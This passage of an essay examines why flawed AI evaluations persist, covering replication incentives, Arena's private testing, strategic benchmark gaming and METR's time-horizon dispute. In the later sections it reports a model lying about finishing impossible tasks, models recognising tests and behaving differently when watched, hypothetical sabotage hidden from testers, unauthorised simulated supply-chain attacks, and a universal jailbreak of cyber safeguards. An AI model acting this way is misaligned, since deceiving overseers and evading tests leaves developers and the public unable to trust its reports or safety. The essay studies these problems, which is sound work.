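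*Collusive and Adversarial Replication* (Bouyamourn, 2024) models such personal ties as the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a potential critic shares in the author's success or embarrassment. Suppose that 30% of the effects researchers look for are real, and that confirming a result earns half as much credit as debunking one. If the effort of checking equals a fifth of the reward for debunking, critics with a tie stronger than about 0.46 stay silent. Making the check almost effortless raises that limit only to about 0.61, so close colleagues still say nothing. Bouyamourn concludes that making checks easier is not enough to ensure that people do them, and that larger fields with fewer social ties are more likely to debunk bad work.

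AI safety is a fairly small field, and social ties like those METR discloses make the model relevant, though they do not show that anyone has kept quiet for a friend's sake.

### Weak papers that researchers kept citing

In other sciences, experts can often recognise weak work but have little to gain from correcting it. SCORE, the largest recent project on research credibility, drew on 3,900 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers repeated studies from 164 of these papers with new data and got a matching result for 49% of them. Two groups of human forecasters predicted the outcomes correctly 76% and 78% of the time.

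One of the most successful forecasters had no special expertise in the subjects. In *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, this forecaster describes skimming 2,578 papers at about two and a half minutes each and finishing first in six of the ten rounds of betting. The bettors gave the papers an average 54% chance of replicating. In a sample of 250, researchers cited the papers that looked unreliable about as often as those that looked solid, with a correlation of −0.05 between a paper's estimated chance of replicating and its yearly citations.

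These forecasters had a financial reason to be right, since the organisers offered about $200,000 in prizes for some 3,000 studies, or roughly $67 a study. But the prizes rewarded them for recognising weak papers, and nobody earned anything by getting one corrected. The scientists who had already cited the papers had not seen these forecasts, so the low correlation shows that weak work was easy to identify, not that scientists ignored a public warning.

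Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, provide better evidence about public warnings. They followed 80 papers from three earlier replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the projects published their results. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is more interesting, but they can't prove this with their data.

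Scientists cite a paper much less after a journal formally retracts it. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a study of biomedical articles in which retracted papers received 45% as many citations as comparable papers within a year, and eventually only 20%. Another study found that retraction did not reduce citations to an author's earlier work if the author had reported the problem, but reduced them by about 10% if someone else had. So researchers do abandon bad work in some circumstances, even when nobody pays them to.

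Clancy notes that a retraction is much less ambiguous than a failed replication, which experts may still dispute. Someone with the authority to retract the paper also sends everyone the same signal. AI benchmarks have nothing quite like this. A journal could retract the paper that introduced a benchmark, but that would not stop companies from reporting scores on it.

### Andrew King's two-year correction

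In January 2026 Andrew King, who studies business at Boston University, described his attempt to correct an article on corporate sustainability. The article, published in the leading journal *Management Science*, had more than 6,000 citations. King first wrote to its authors in September 2023 to say that he couldn't reproduce their method and that they seemed to have labelled an important result as statistically significant when it was not. He says they never answered, even after he sent about six more emails. Colleagues he asked for help told him they were too busy or wanted to avoid a conflict, and one eminent professor admitted to being too much of a coward.

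King then submitted a critical comment to the journal, which rejected it after reviewers objected to his tone. The authors admitted to the editor that the label was wrong and called it a typing error, but the journal still refused to publish a correction. King complained publicly on LinkedIn. Within days he heard that a correction would appear, and that the authors had submitted one before his post but the journal had misplaced it. A newer journal that welcomes replications published his full study in the spring of 2025.

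King's more serious complaint was about the method. The article reported close matches for 98% of the companies it studied, but King could match fewer than 15%. After he complained to two of the authors' universities, the authors acknowledged that the description of the method was wrong and said it came from a study they had cut from the paper. One university found poor practice but no intentional falsehood, and called the problem minor. The other would not tell King what, if anything, it would do. More than two years after his first email, the journal had corrected the label but not the description of the method.

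This is King's side of the dispute, and it may leave out facts that favor the other side. But the authors conceded both factual points, so a lack of proof can't explain the delay. King had enough time and skill to find the errors and persisted without any obvious reward. A collaborator joked that the two of them were too old to worry about promotion, which a younger researcher could not have said. But King had no power over the journal, whose editors had little to gain from admitting a mistake.

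### Whether reputation and conscience pay instead

Even when nobody pays for a good critique, it can build the critic's reputation, lead to a job or satisfy a conscience. If these rewards were large, critical papers should attract attention and help their authors' careers.

*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examines how much attention published criticism receives in the *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious journals in economics, where such attention should be easy to find. Between 2010 and 2020, the journal published 56 comments challenging its own earlier articles. The comments received an average of seven citations a year, against 74 for the original articles over the same period, and had no visible effect on how often people cited the originals. Even in three of the profession's leading journals, only 41 of 205 references to the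 criticised articles also cited the comment.

Comments made up more than a tenth of the journal's papers in the 1980s but only 2 to 3% in recent years. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that he believed comments counted less toward tenure than other publications. Another former editor, Robert Moffitt, suspected that many economists would rather criticise an old paper within a new one than write a comment. Some comments may also deserve little attention, since they raise minor points or confirm the original result. But the pattern persisted when Ankel-Peters and colleagues looked only at comments that they or the economists involved thought people should cite.

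Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to replicate an AI paper and could not match its results. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that a journal rejected her study for lacking novelty. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) plans a journal where researchers can get credit for replications, and others have proposed a machine learning conference track for refutations. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, doubts that more places to publish will by themselves make universities value this work when they hire.

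Some critics do well, however. The study of ignored comments won a prize, according to WEAI's *2025 Best EI Article Award Announced*. Publications about the shortcomings of AI benchmarks have multiplied since 2023, which suggests that they benefit their authors. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars while publicly criticising developers' safety reports. In each case, the reward was for a broad critique or a continuing programme of work. The reward for getting a single answer key or safety report changed seems to be much smaller.

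Every known flaw has already had at least one critic with enough reason to publish. The prospect of a better reputation may motivate people to write the first paper about a flaw but do little to motivate the emails, follow-up tests and arguments that come afterwards. If so, a lack of reward explains why corrections stall after publication better than it explains any shortage of criticism.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to test explanations that assume people don't care. He considers the theory that hospitals gave sick babies a harmful intravenous feed because parents were indifferent. If that were true, few parents would have gone to great lengths to avoid it, yet some drove for hours every month to get a safer version from another state. By the same test, AI researchers are not generally indifferent to flaws. Stein-Perlman, for example, took it upon himself to review companies' safety reports.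 But such efforts depend on a few unusual people and can stop when one of them moves on to other work, as Stein-Perlman did.

Research on corporate fraud shows that rewards matter but are not enough. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that reputation was generally a weak incentive to expose fraud, except for journalists covering large cases. Money helped explain why employees came forward. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes their conclusion that employees seem to lose by speaking up, unless they can sue for part of the money the government recovers.

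But short sellers, who had the strongest financial reasons to expose a fraud, did so less often than employees. An earlier draft, quoted in hicksian (2008), *paradox of whistle blowing*, attributes this to access to information, since employees could see the fraud from inside. The difference counts against the view that critics mainly lack a reward. In AI, a large prize for exposing flaws in a company's internal monitoring would do little for outsiders who can't examine it. The company's staff can, but they would have to risk their jobs to claim the prize.

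## The view that developers gain from leaving them in place

A developer can fix many flaws in its own tests without persuading anyone outside the company, but it also sells the model being tested. If it gains more from leaving a flaw in place than from fixing it, giving critics more money and better rewards will produce stronger proof of the flaw, which the developer can continue to ignore.

A developer could gain from leaving flaws in place in three ways. Flattering scores help to sell a model, while a stricter safety test may delay its release. The developer also decides much of what outsiders may examine and publish, so it can keep a flaw from becoming an embarrassment. This can happen without anyone lying, since a marketing team with forty scores and room for eight will naturally print the good ones.

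### What developers advertise

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied press releases and blog posts from 11 developers about 139 models released in 2025. They recorded every benchmark mentioned, 231 in total, and sorted them by what each benchmark's creators say it measures.

Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. A customer comparing two new models will therefore often find that their developers reported different tests. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning,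 and xAI once used it as evidence of "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers had also helped to write 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use these scores to tell a story of progress and put market positioning before scientific comparison. Their figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it. The choice of benchmarks could be this scattered because each company picked the tests on which it did best, or because the companies sell different products, such as image models and programming agents. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the scores that developers measured but didn't report.

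None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety. However, Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards, where companies report most of their safety tests, so this finding is about what companies advertise rather than what they test.

More than 60% of developers' mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its audit of the test's wrong answers. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism hardly affects a benchmark's popularity. But the audit appeared in July, so roughly half the mentions would have come later even if developers had spread them evenly over the test's first year. Still, developers kept quoting the scores after the audit.

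In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi suggests that every large developer should run all the tests that any of them runs, to remedy this kind of selection.

### Meta's 27 private entries

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

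*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests. It found that some companies entered several unnamed versions of a model, saw the scores privately and made only their preferred version public. It traced 27 such versions entered between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from university laboratories.

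Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

expected best score = true score + *c* × standard error

where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. Suppose that every version deserves 1,200 points and the standard error is 10. A company that enters one version can expect to score 1,200, and a company that enters 27 can expect its best to score 1,220.

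Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. They entered one model twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical entries overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks its highest-scoring version benefits from this noise. The response estimated the gain at about 11 points for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. The formula gives the same gain if the standard error is about 5.

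The organisers had a stronger objection to the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had reported a simulated gain of around 100 points from ten versions, and they replied that this depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The paper also gives a second figure, about 50 points from 20 versions, which doesn't fit the first.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fair gain. If the versions really differ, the winner is better at pleasing Arena's voters and will keep its lead when new votes come in. The organisers think a good benchmark should reveal such differences. Singh and colleagues reply that a model can improve on Arena without improving elsewhere. When they trained a small model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. The organisers object that ArenaHard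 uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters.

The Llama 4 case supports the critics. Meta entered a version of the model in Arena that was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena's organisers said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

Neither side was neutral. The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclose that Cohere also enters its own models on Arena.

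### What Arena changed

Arena made its first changes within a month. Under the May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's April 2026 policy, applies a similar label to any model first tested anonymously. This deals with most of the luck in the published score. The table compares the April 2026 policy with the critics' requests.

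| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Results go privately to the developer, which may withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit, such as three private versions at a time | Several versions allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
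| Show voters the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain | Mostly equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena adopted the recommendation that did not disadvantage developers and still let them hide disappointing scores. It defends private testing on principle, saying it helps companies find their best models. Some developers might also stop testing early versions there if every failure became public. The dispute may therefore be an honest disagreement about what the site is for.

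Arena also has a growing commercial reason to keep developers happy. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and The Next Web reported that by June 2026 these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Private testing began long before these sales, so they can't have caused it, but banning private testing would now displease paying customers.

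### How a developer can exploit an honest test

A developer can gain from a flawed benchmark even if nobody leaks the questions or hides a score. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, models this as a game between an evaluator who wants models to be good at everything that matters to society and a developer who wants a high score. Each knows about only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer often knows about more of them.

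In a simplified example, four tasks matter equally, but the evaluator knows how to test only two. The developer knows about all four and has eight weeks to improve its model. The model's score on each task is 10 times the square root of the number of weeks the developer spends on it, so each additional week on a task helps less than the one before.

| What the developer expects | Score on the two tested tasks | Score on the other two | Average over all four |
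|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has published the two tasks | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Any of the four might come up | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Only the same two ever come up | 20 | 0 | 10 |

When the evaluator publishes the test, the developer spends four weeks on each of the two tested tasks and gets an excellent score for a lopsided model. If the evaluator keeps the test secret and draws a task at random, the developer's best strategy is to spend two weeks on each of the four tasks, which lowers the score but improves the model. This works even if the evaluator doesn't know how to test the other two tasks, as long as the developer doesn't realise that.

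Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out something that matters. With a single random task, the loss to society is at most

4 × *B* × *D*

where *B* is the most that the choice of model can change any task's score. *D* measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from what society cares about, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Honest improvement is therefore the developer's best response when it expects the evaluator to test whatever matters.

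The secret wears out, though. A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use more, and each task it uses tells the developer something about the next test. After *t* rounds of *k* tasks, from a universe of *N* possible tasks, the upper limit on the loss has reached this fraction of its maximum:

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

With 400 possible tasks and 16 in each round, the fraction reaches one half after 25 rounds. With one task per round, it takes 400 rounds, but each score is about four times as noisy.

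The evaluator can recover by finding out what the test has missed, for instance from reports of failures in real use, and changing the mix of tasks. The developer's knowledge then goes out of date. Truong and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how many tasks to use per round, based on how fast the evaluator can change the mix. With 400 possible pass-or-fail tasks, half of which the model passes, an evaluator who replaces a tenth of the mix each round should use about three tasks per round, and one who replaces a fifth can use about five.

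Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds of the game, using tasks built from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The evaluator began with tasks covering only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing without corrections, but peaked and then shrank with them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default.

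This is a theory of what a self-interested developer would do, and it doesn't show that any company has done it. The remedy, keeping test questions secret, also makes them hard for outsiders to check. FutureHouse could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. The remedy also requires an evaluator separate from the developer, since a company that writes its own safety tests knows the questions.

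### The cost of waiting a week

Competition gives a developer another reason to avoid a stricter test. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that companies recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. He said every week of delay cuts into this period (quoted in Willison, 2026).

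Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, not defending weak tests. He also had a personal interest, since he was leaving a think tank to build a policy team at OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But the argument holds for any test that must finish before release.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model earns $1 billion over 16 weeks and that rivals will catch up on a fixed date. Each week of delay then costs the company $62.5 million, almost 200 times the cost of running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times. The delay from a better test may therefore cost a developer more than the computing.

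The loss is this large only if competitors don't wait too. If every company had to spend an extra week on testing, each would keep most of its profitable period. A developer could therefore sincerely support a stricter test for the whole industry and still refuse to adopt it alone.

Many corrections would not delay a release, however. A company can explain its thresholds or narrow an exaggerated claim while other staff prepare the launch, and a benchmark's owners can fix its answer key at any time. Competition is a good explanation for rushed testing before a release, but it does not explain well why a flaw stays in a company's reports from one model to the next.

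### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 started an argument about who should decide that a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from getting help with cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts developed a *universal jailbreak*, a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

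OpenAI relied on other outside red-teamers, and reported that the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks these testers had found and verified. This is weaker evidence than a new attempt by AISI would have been. Blocking known attacks doesn't show how long an expert would need to find another one, and the earlier six-hour figure was a measure of that time.

In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that no developer, including OpenAI, should decide whether to release its own model to the public. He objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that its new safeguards were sound, because testing by government institutes was voluntary and companies did not have to act on the results. He accepted that the safeguards might be sound and did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. Anthropic had kept its comparable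 Mythos model from the general public, but nothing would have stopped it from releasing the model as OpenAI did.

The American government soon became more involved, but this did not settle the question. The White House intervened over access to Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. By late June, developers no longer had complete control over their release dates. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported OpenAI's announcement that the government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow time for safety evaluations.

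OpenAI's control over what outsiders publish is also incomplete. METR still published its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI reviewed them. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks reach a target through the software it depends on.

### The developers' case

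Developers pay for much of the testing that critics find inadequate. Before the full release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-class GPU hours to search its own model automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, which few outside critics could afford.

They also publish results that make their models look bad. The GPT-5.5 system card reports Apollo Research's finding that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo also saw signs of evaluation awareness in more samples, 22.1% compared with 17.3%. OpenAI added that in its own staff's programming work, GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, meaning it more often acted against its developers' intentions.

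These admissions count in OpenAI's favour, but making them did the company little harm. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm than its predecessors, so nothing it reported threatened the release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also conceded that a model passed a danger threshold, which is a more burdensome admission because it obliges the company to add safeguards. Even then, the motive may be mixed. Transformer quotes Sam Altman's complaint, in a discussion of Mythos, that it is "incredible marketing" to announce a bomb and then offer to sell people a shelter. Altman runs a rival company, but his point applies to OpenAI too, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also very good at programming.

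The developers' best argument is that they also suffer when a bad test hides a real fault, which gives them much the same interest as the public in finding it. Customers won't keep paying for a model that reports unfinished work as done, and the company's own programmers use the model too.

A developer's interests diverge from the public's when the harm falls on other people. Suppose an extra week of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. The public could expect to save $200 million. If the developer would bear a tenth of the damage, it could expect to save only $20 million, which is less than the $62.5 million it would lose by waiting. It would gain from the extra testing only if it expected to bear more than about 31% of the damage. These figures are invented too, and they ignore what users lose by waiting for a better model, but they show how a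 company can sincerely fear an accident and still test too little.

### Self-interest or lack of time

A hurried team with no bad motives would produce many of the same flaws. It would explain its results poorly and might release a model before outsiders had finished checking it. Haste and self-interest also overlap as explanations, because a company sets its own release dates and may choose an early one for commercial reasons.

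Whom an error favours is limited evidence of why it persists. Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous, which suits a developer who wants to release it, but an honest team in a hurry would make the same mistake because good elicitation takes work. Comparing tests within one company would reveal more. If a developer gave its model many attempts and the best tools on the benchmarks it advertises, but one attempt and poor tools on its dangerous-capability tests, lack of time would be a weak explanation. Google DeepMind's recalculation of its AI research score is evidence against self-interest, because it raised the score and made the model look more dangerous.

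Corrections that take almost no time are the best test of this view, because a lack of time can't explain why they aren't made. Arena already has the scores of the private versions and could publish them with very little work, and any developer could publish its own, yet the scores remain private. Meta also had time to test Llama 4 on Arena, where it could advertise its ranking.

The evidence that developers act out of self-interest is therefore good for advertised scores and much weaker for safety tests. Anthropic now states which scores it considers notable, as Stein-Perlman had asked, although this makes its conclusions easier to attack. AISI's failure to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards may have been an ordinary technical mistake in the rush before launch. A new test after the launch would not have delayed it, so OpenAI's willingness to allow one would be better evidence of its motives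 than the missed check in April.

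## The view that the flaws are hard to fix or still disputed

Some flaws persist because nobody knows a reliable way to fix them. Arena could publish the scores of its private entries in an afternoon, but even a well-intentioned developer cannot reliably stop its models from recognising safety tests. Other flaws persist because competent people disagree about whether they are flaws. Both kinds could persist even if critics had plenty of money and developers had nothing to gain from delay.

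This explanation is easy to abuse, since anyone who doesn't want to fix a flaw can call it hard to fix. It is more believable when people who would benefit from fixing the flaw have tried and failed.

### What makers of safety benchmarks say

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects including mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university.

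A safety benchmark usually depends on people to decide which answers are harmful, and the interviewees found it hard to get those people to agree. The maker of a mental-health benchmark said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm consistently. He organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to help his experts agree. Another interviewee thought such disagreement was worth recording and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of opinion, because people in different parts of the world worry about different stereotypes.

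Suppose six out of ten raters call an answer harmful and four call it harmless. If the benchmark follows the majority, it fails a model that four raters would have passed. Training the raters more might persuade nine of the ten to agree, but it would be hard to tell whether they had learned to recognise harm or just to apply the organisers' definition. Publishing the six-to-four split is more honest, but a developer still has to decide whether its model should give the answer.

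Benchmarks also go out of date. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older set of questions would miss. He also assumed that any question he published would soon end up in developers' training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each of his datasets and planned to replace them.

He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to. One said that the new data he would need was hard to get, which supports the view that repairs are difficult. But the group mostly blamed weak incentives and the time and money required. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but lost motivation after putting it online, presenting it at a conference and never finding out whether anyone used it. His account fits better with the view that corrections go unrewarded.

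The interviewees in industry based safety decisions about their own products on red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback, rather than on published benchmarks. They kept adapting their methods. A flaw in a public benchmark matters less to a company that has stopped depending on it, which may be another reason nobody fixes it. Outsiders rarely see the internal tests, so they can't tell whether those are better.

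Five interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Li and colleagues recruited interviewees mainly through their own contacts and social media. Even if they had chosen the five at random, finding that four never updated their benchmarks would be consistent with anywhere from about 28% to 99% of all benchmark makers never doing so. They also acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent, but that probably doesn't explain why people admitted to neglecting their own benchmarks.

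### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case of a flaw without a good remedy. How badly it undermines a safety test depends on how often the model detects that it is being tested.

Suppose a model sabotages 10% of tasks of a certain kind in real use, but never does so when it recognises a test. The table shows what a tester would see.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Sabotage rate in the tests | Chance that 100 tests show no sabotage |
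|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 2% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 90% |

If a model recognised 99% of tests as tests, even a set of 1,000 tests would show no sabotage more than a third of the time. A perfectly safe model would produce the same result, so the tester could not tell the two models apart. The tester also cannot assume that real behaviour is worse than the results suggest, because a model that treats a scenario as a game might do things in it that it would never do in a real situation.

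Testers often detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. They can discard the attempts in which the model mentions a test, but it may have recognised the test in other attempts without writing that down. The remaining attempts may also come from milder scenarios that looked less like tests.

Apollo Research ran into this problem in early 2026, when it concluded that its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Apollo specialises in tests for deception and had access to the model, whereas many critics lack such expertise or access. It also had little to gain from saying its own tests were inconclusive.

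Developers and researchers have tried several ways to deal with models recognising tests. They can make a test more realistic, for instance by basing it on real users' requests, which removes the obvious clues. But a more capable model may detect subtler ones, and the rare disasters that most need testing are the hardest to imitate because there are few real examples to copy. Researchers can also look for patterns of activity inside a model that appear when it recognises a test, and suppress them. This helps show how much recognition affects behaviour, but it may change the model in other ways too, and researchers can't be sure they have found every relevant pattern. Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem, but it can't show whether a model is safe before release.

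These methods help but don't solve the problem. In April, Apollo still saw signs of evaluation awareness in more than a fifth of its samples from GPT-5.5, and in August, Anthropic listed evaluation awareness as a remaining limitation of its risk report.

But the lack of a fix does not excuse every omission. The blogger cheema asked Anthropic to estimate how much evaluation awareness changes its models' behaviour. A developer could publish an estimate with wide margins of error long before anyone knows how to build a test that models can't recognise.

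### The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR finds a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

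METR plots these horizons against models' release dates, and the graph has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 20 January 2026) argues that the graph cannot support any meaningful conclusions.

#### Witkin's criticism

Most of Witkin's objections concern the human times. METR's original set had 170 tasks, 97 of them from a collection of software problems called HCAST. For those 97, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. METR also paid a bonus for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task.

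The engineers also lacked background knowledge. When METR timed some of them on problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff, who knew the code. If a task takes one of these engineers five hours but would take a specialist one hour, a five-hour horizon overstates how much of the specialist's work the model can replace.

Witkin also objected that models may have seen some of the solutions during training, and that the tasks are tidier than real work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and seldom penalize a single mistake. METR had itself rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

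Other critics had already complained about the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 were. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

#### METR's answer

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. Two days later, one of the main creators of the measure published a note on the METR site that addressed several of the same criticisms without naming Witkin. The author conceded that top engineers would be faster than METR's recruits and that the tasks differ from real work in many ways, but stood by the trend and considered the rate of growth more important than any one model's horizon.

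The disagreement is largely about whether errors in the human times affect that rate. Suppose models' measured horizon grows from 10 to 160 minutes over 16 months, doubling every four months. If every human time is five times too long, the true horizon grows from 2 to 32 minutes and still doubles every four months. But if only the times for the long tasks are five times too long, the true horizon grows from 10 to 32 minutes and doubles only about every nine and a half months.

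Witkin thinks something like this may have happened, because specialist knowledge probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. METR's author replied that the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so such an error would matter little. Over that range, a fivefold error for the longest tasks lengthens the doubling time by only about a fifth. The reply is therefore a good defense of the long-run trend, but a much weaker defense of a claim that progress has recently sped up. The note itself quotes a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human completion times.

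#### The revisions

On 29 January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Under the new version, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days under the old one. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

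METR also found a mistake in its statistical method in March, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that a single person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the true value. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by a further 25 to 40%, although METR considers the correction very uncertain.

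The new tasks soon became too easy for more capable models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) told donors that the expanded set was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. By May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's researchers described the next update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Witkin's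 complaint that tidy tasks make models look better than they are. But someone has to judge the answers to open-ended tasks, so METR now faces the same problem as the benchmark makers whose raters disagreed.

#### What outsiders found

Two outside groups have reanalysed METR's data. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed this relation to curve and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

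At the end of November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The table compares Witkin's main criticisms with the evidence that has appeared since.

| Witkin's criticism | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Human times are too long | METR agrees that they probably are, but ErnestScribbler finds that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47% |
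| Models may have seen the solutions | METR finds that leaving out public tasks changes most horizons by 5 to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40% |
| Margins of error ignore doubts about human times | Including these doubts widens them by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler |
| The growth rate is unreliable too | The doubling time changes by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations |

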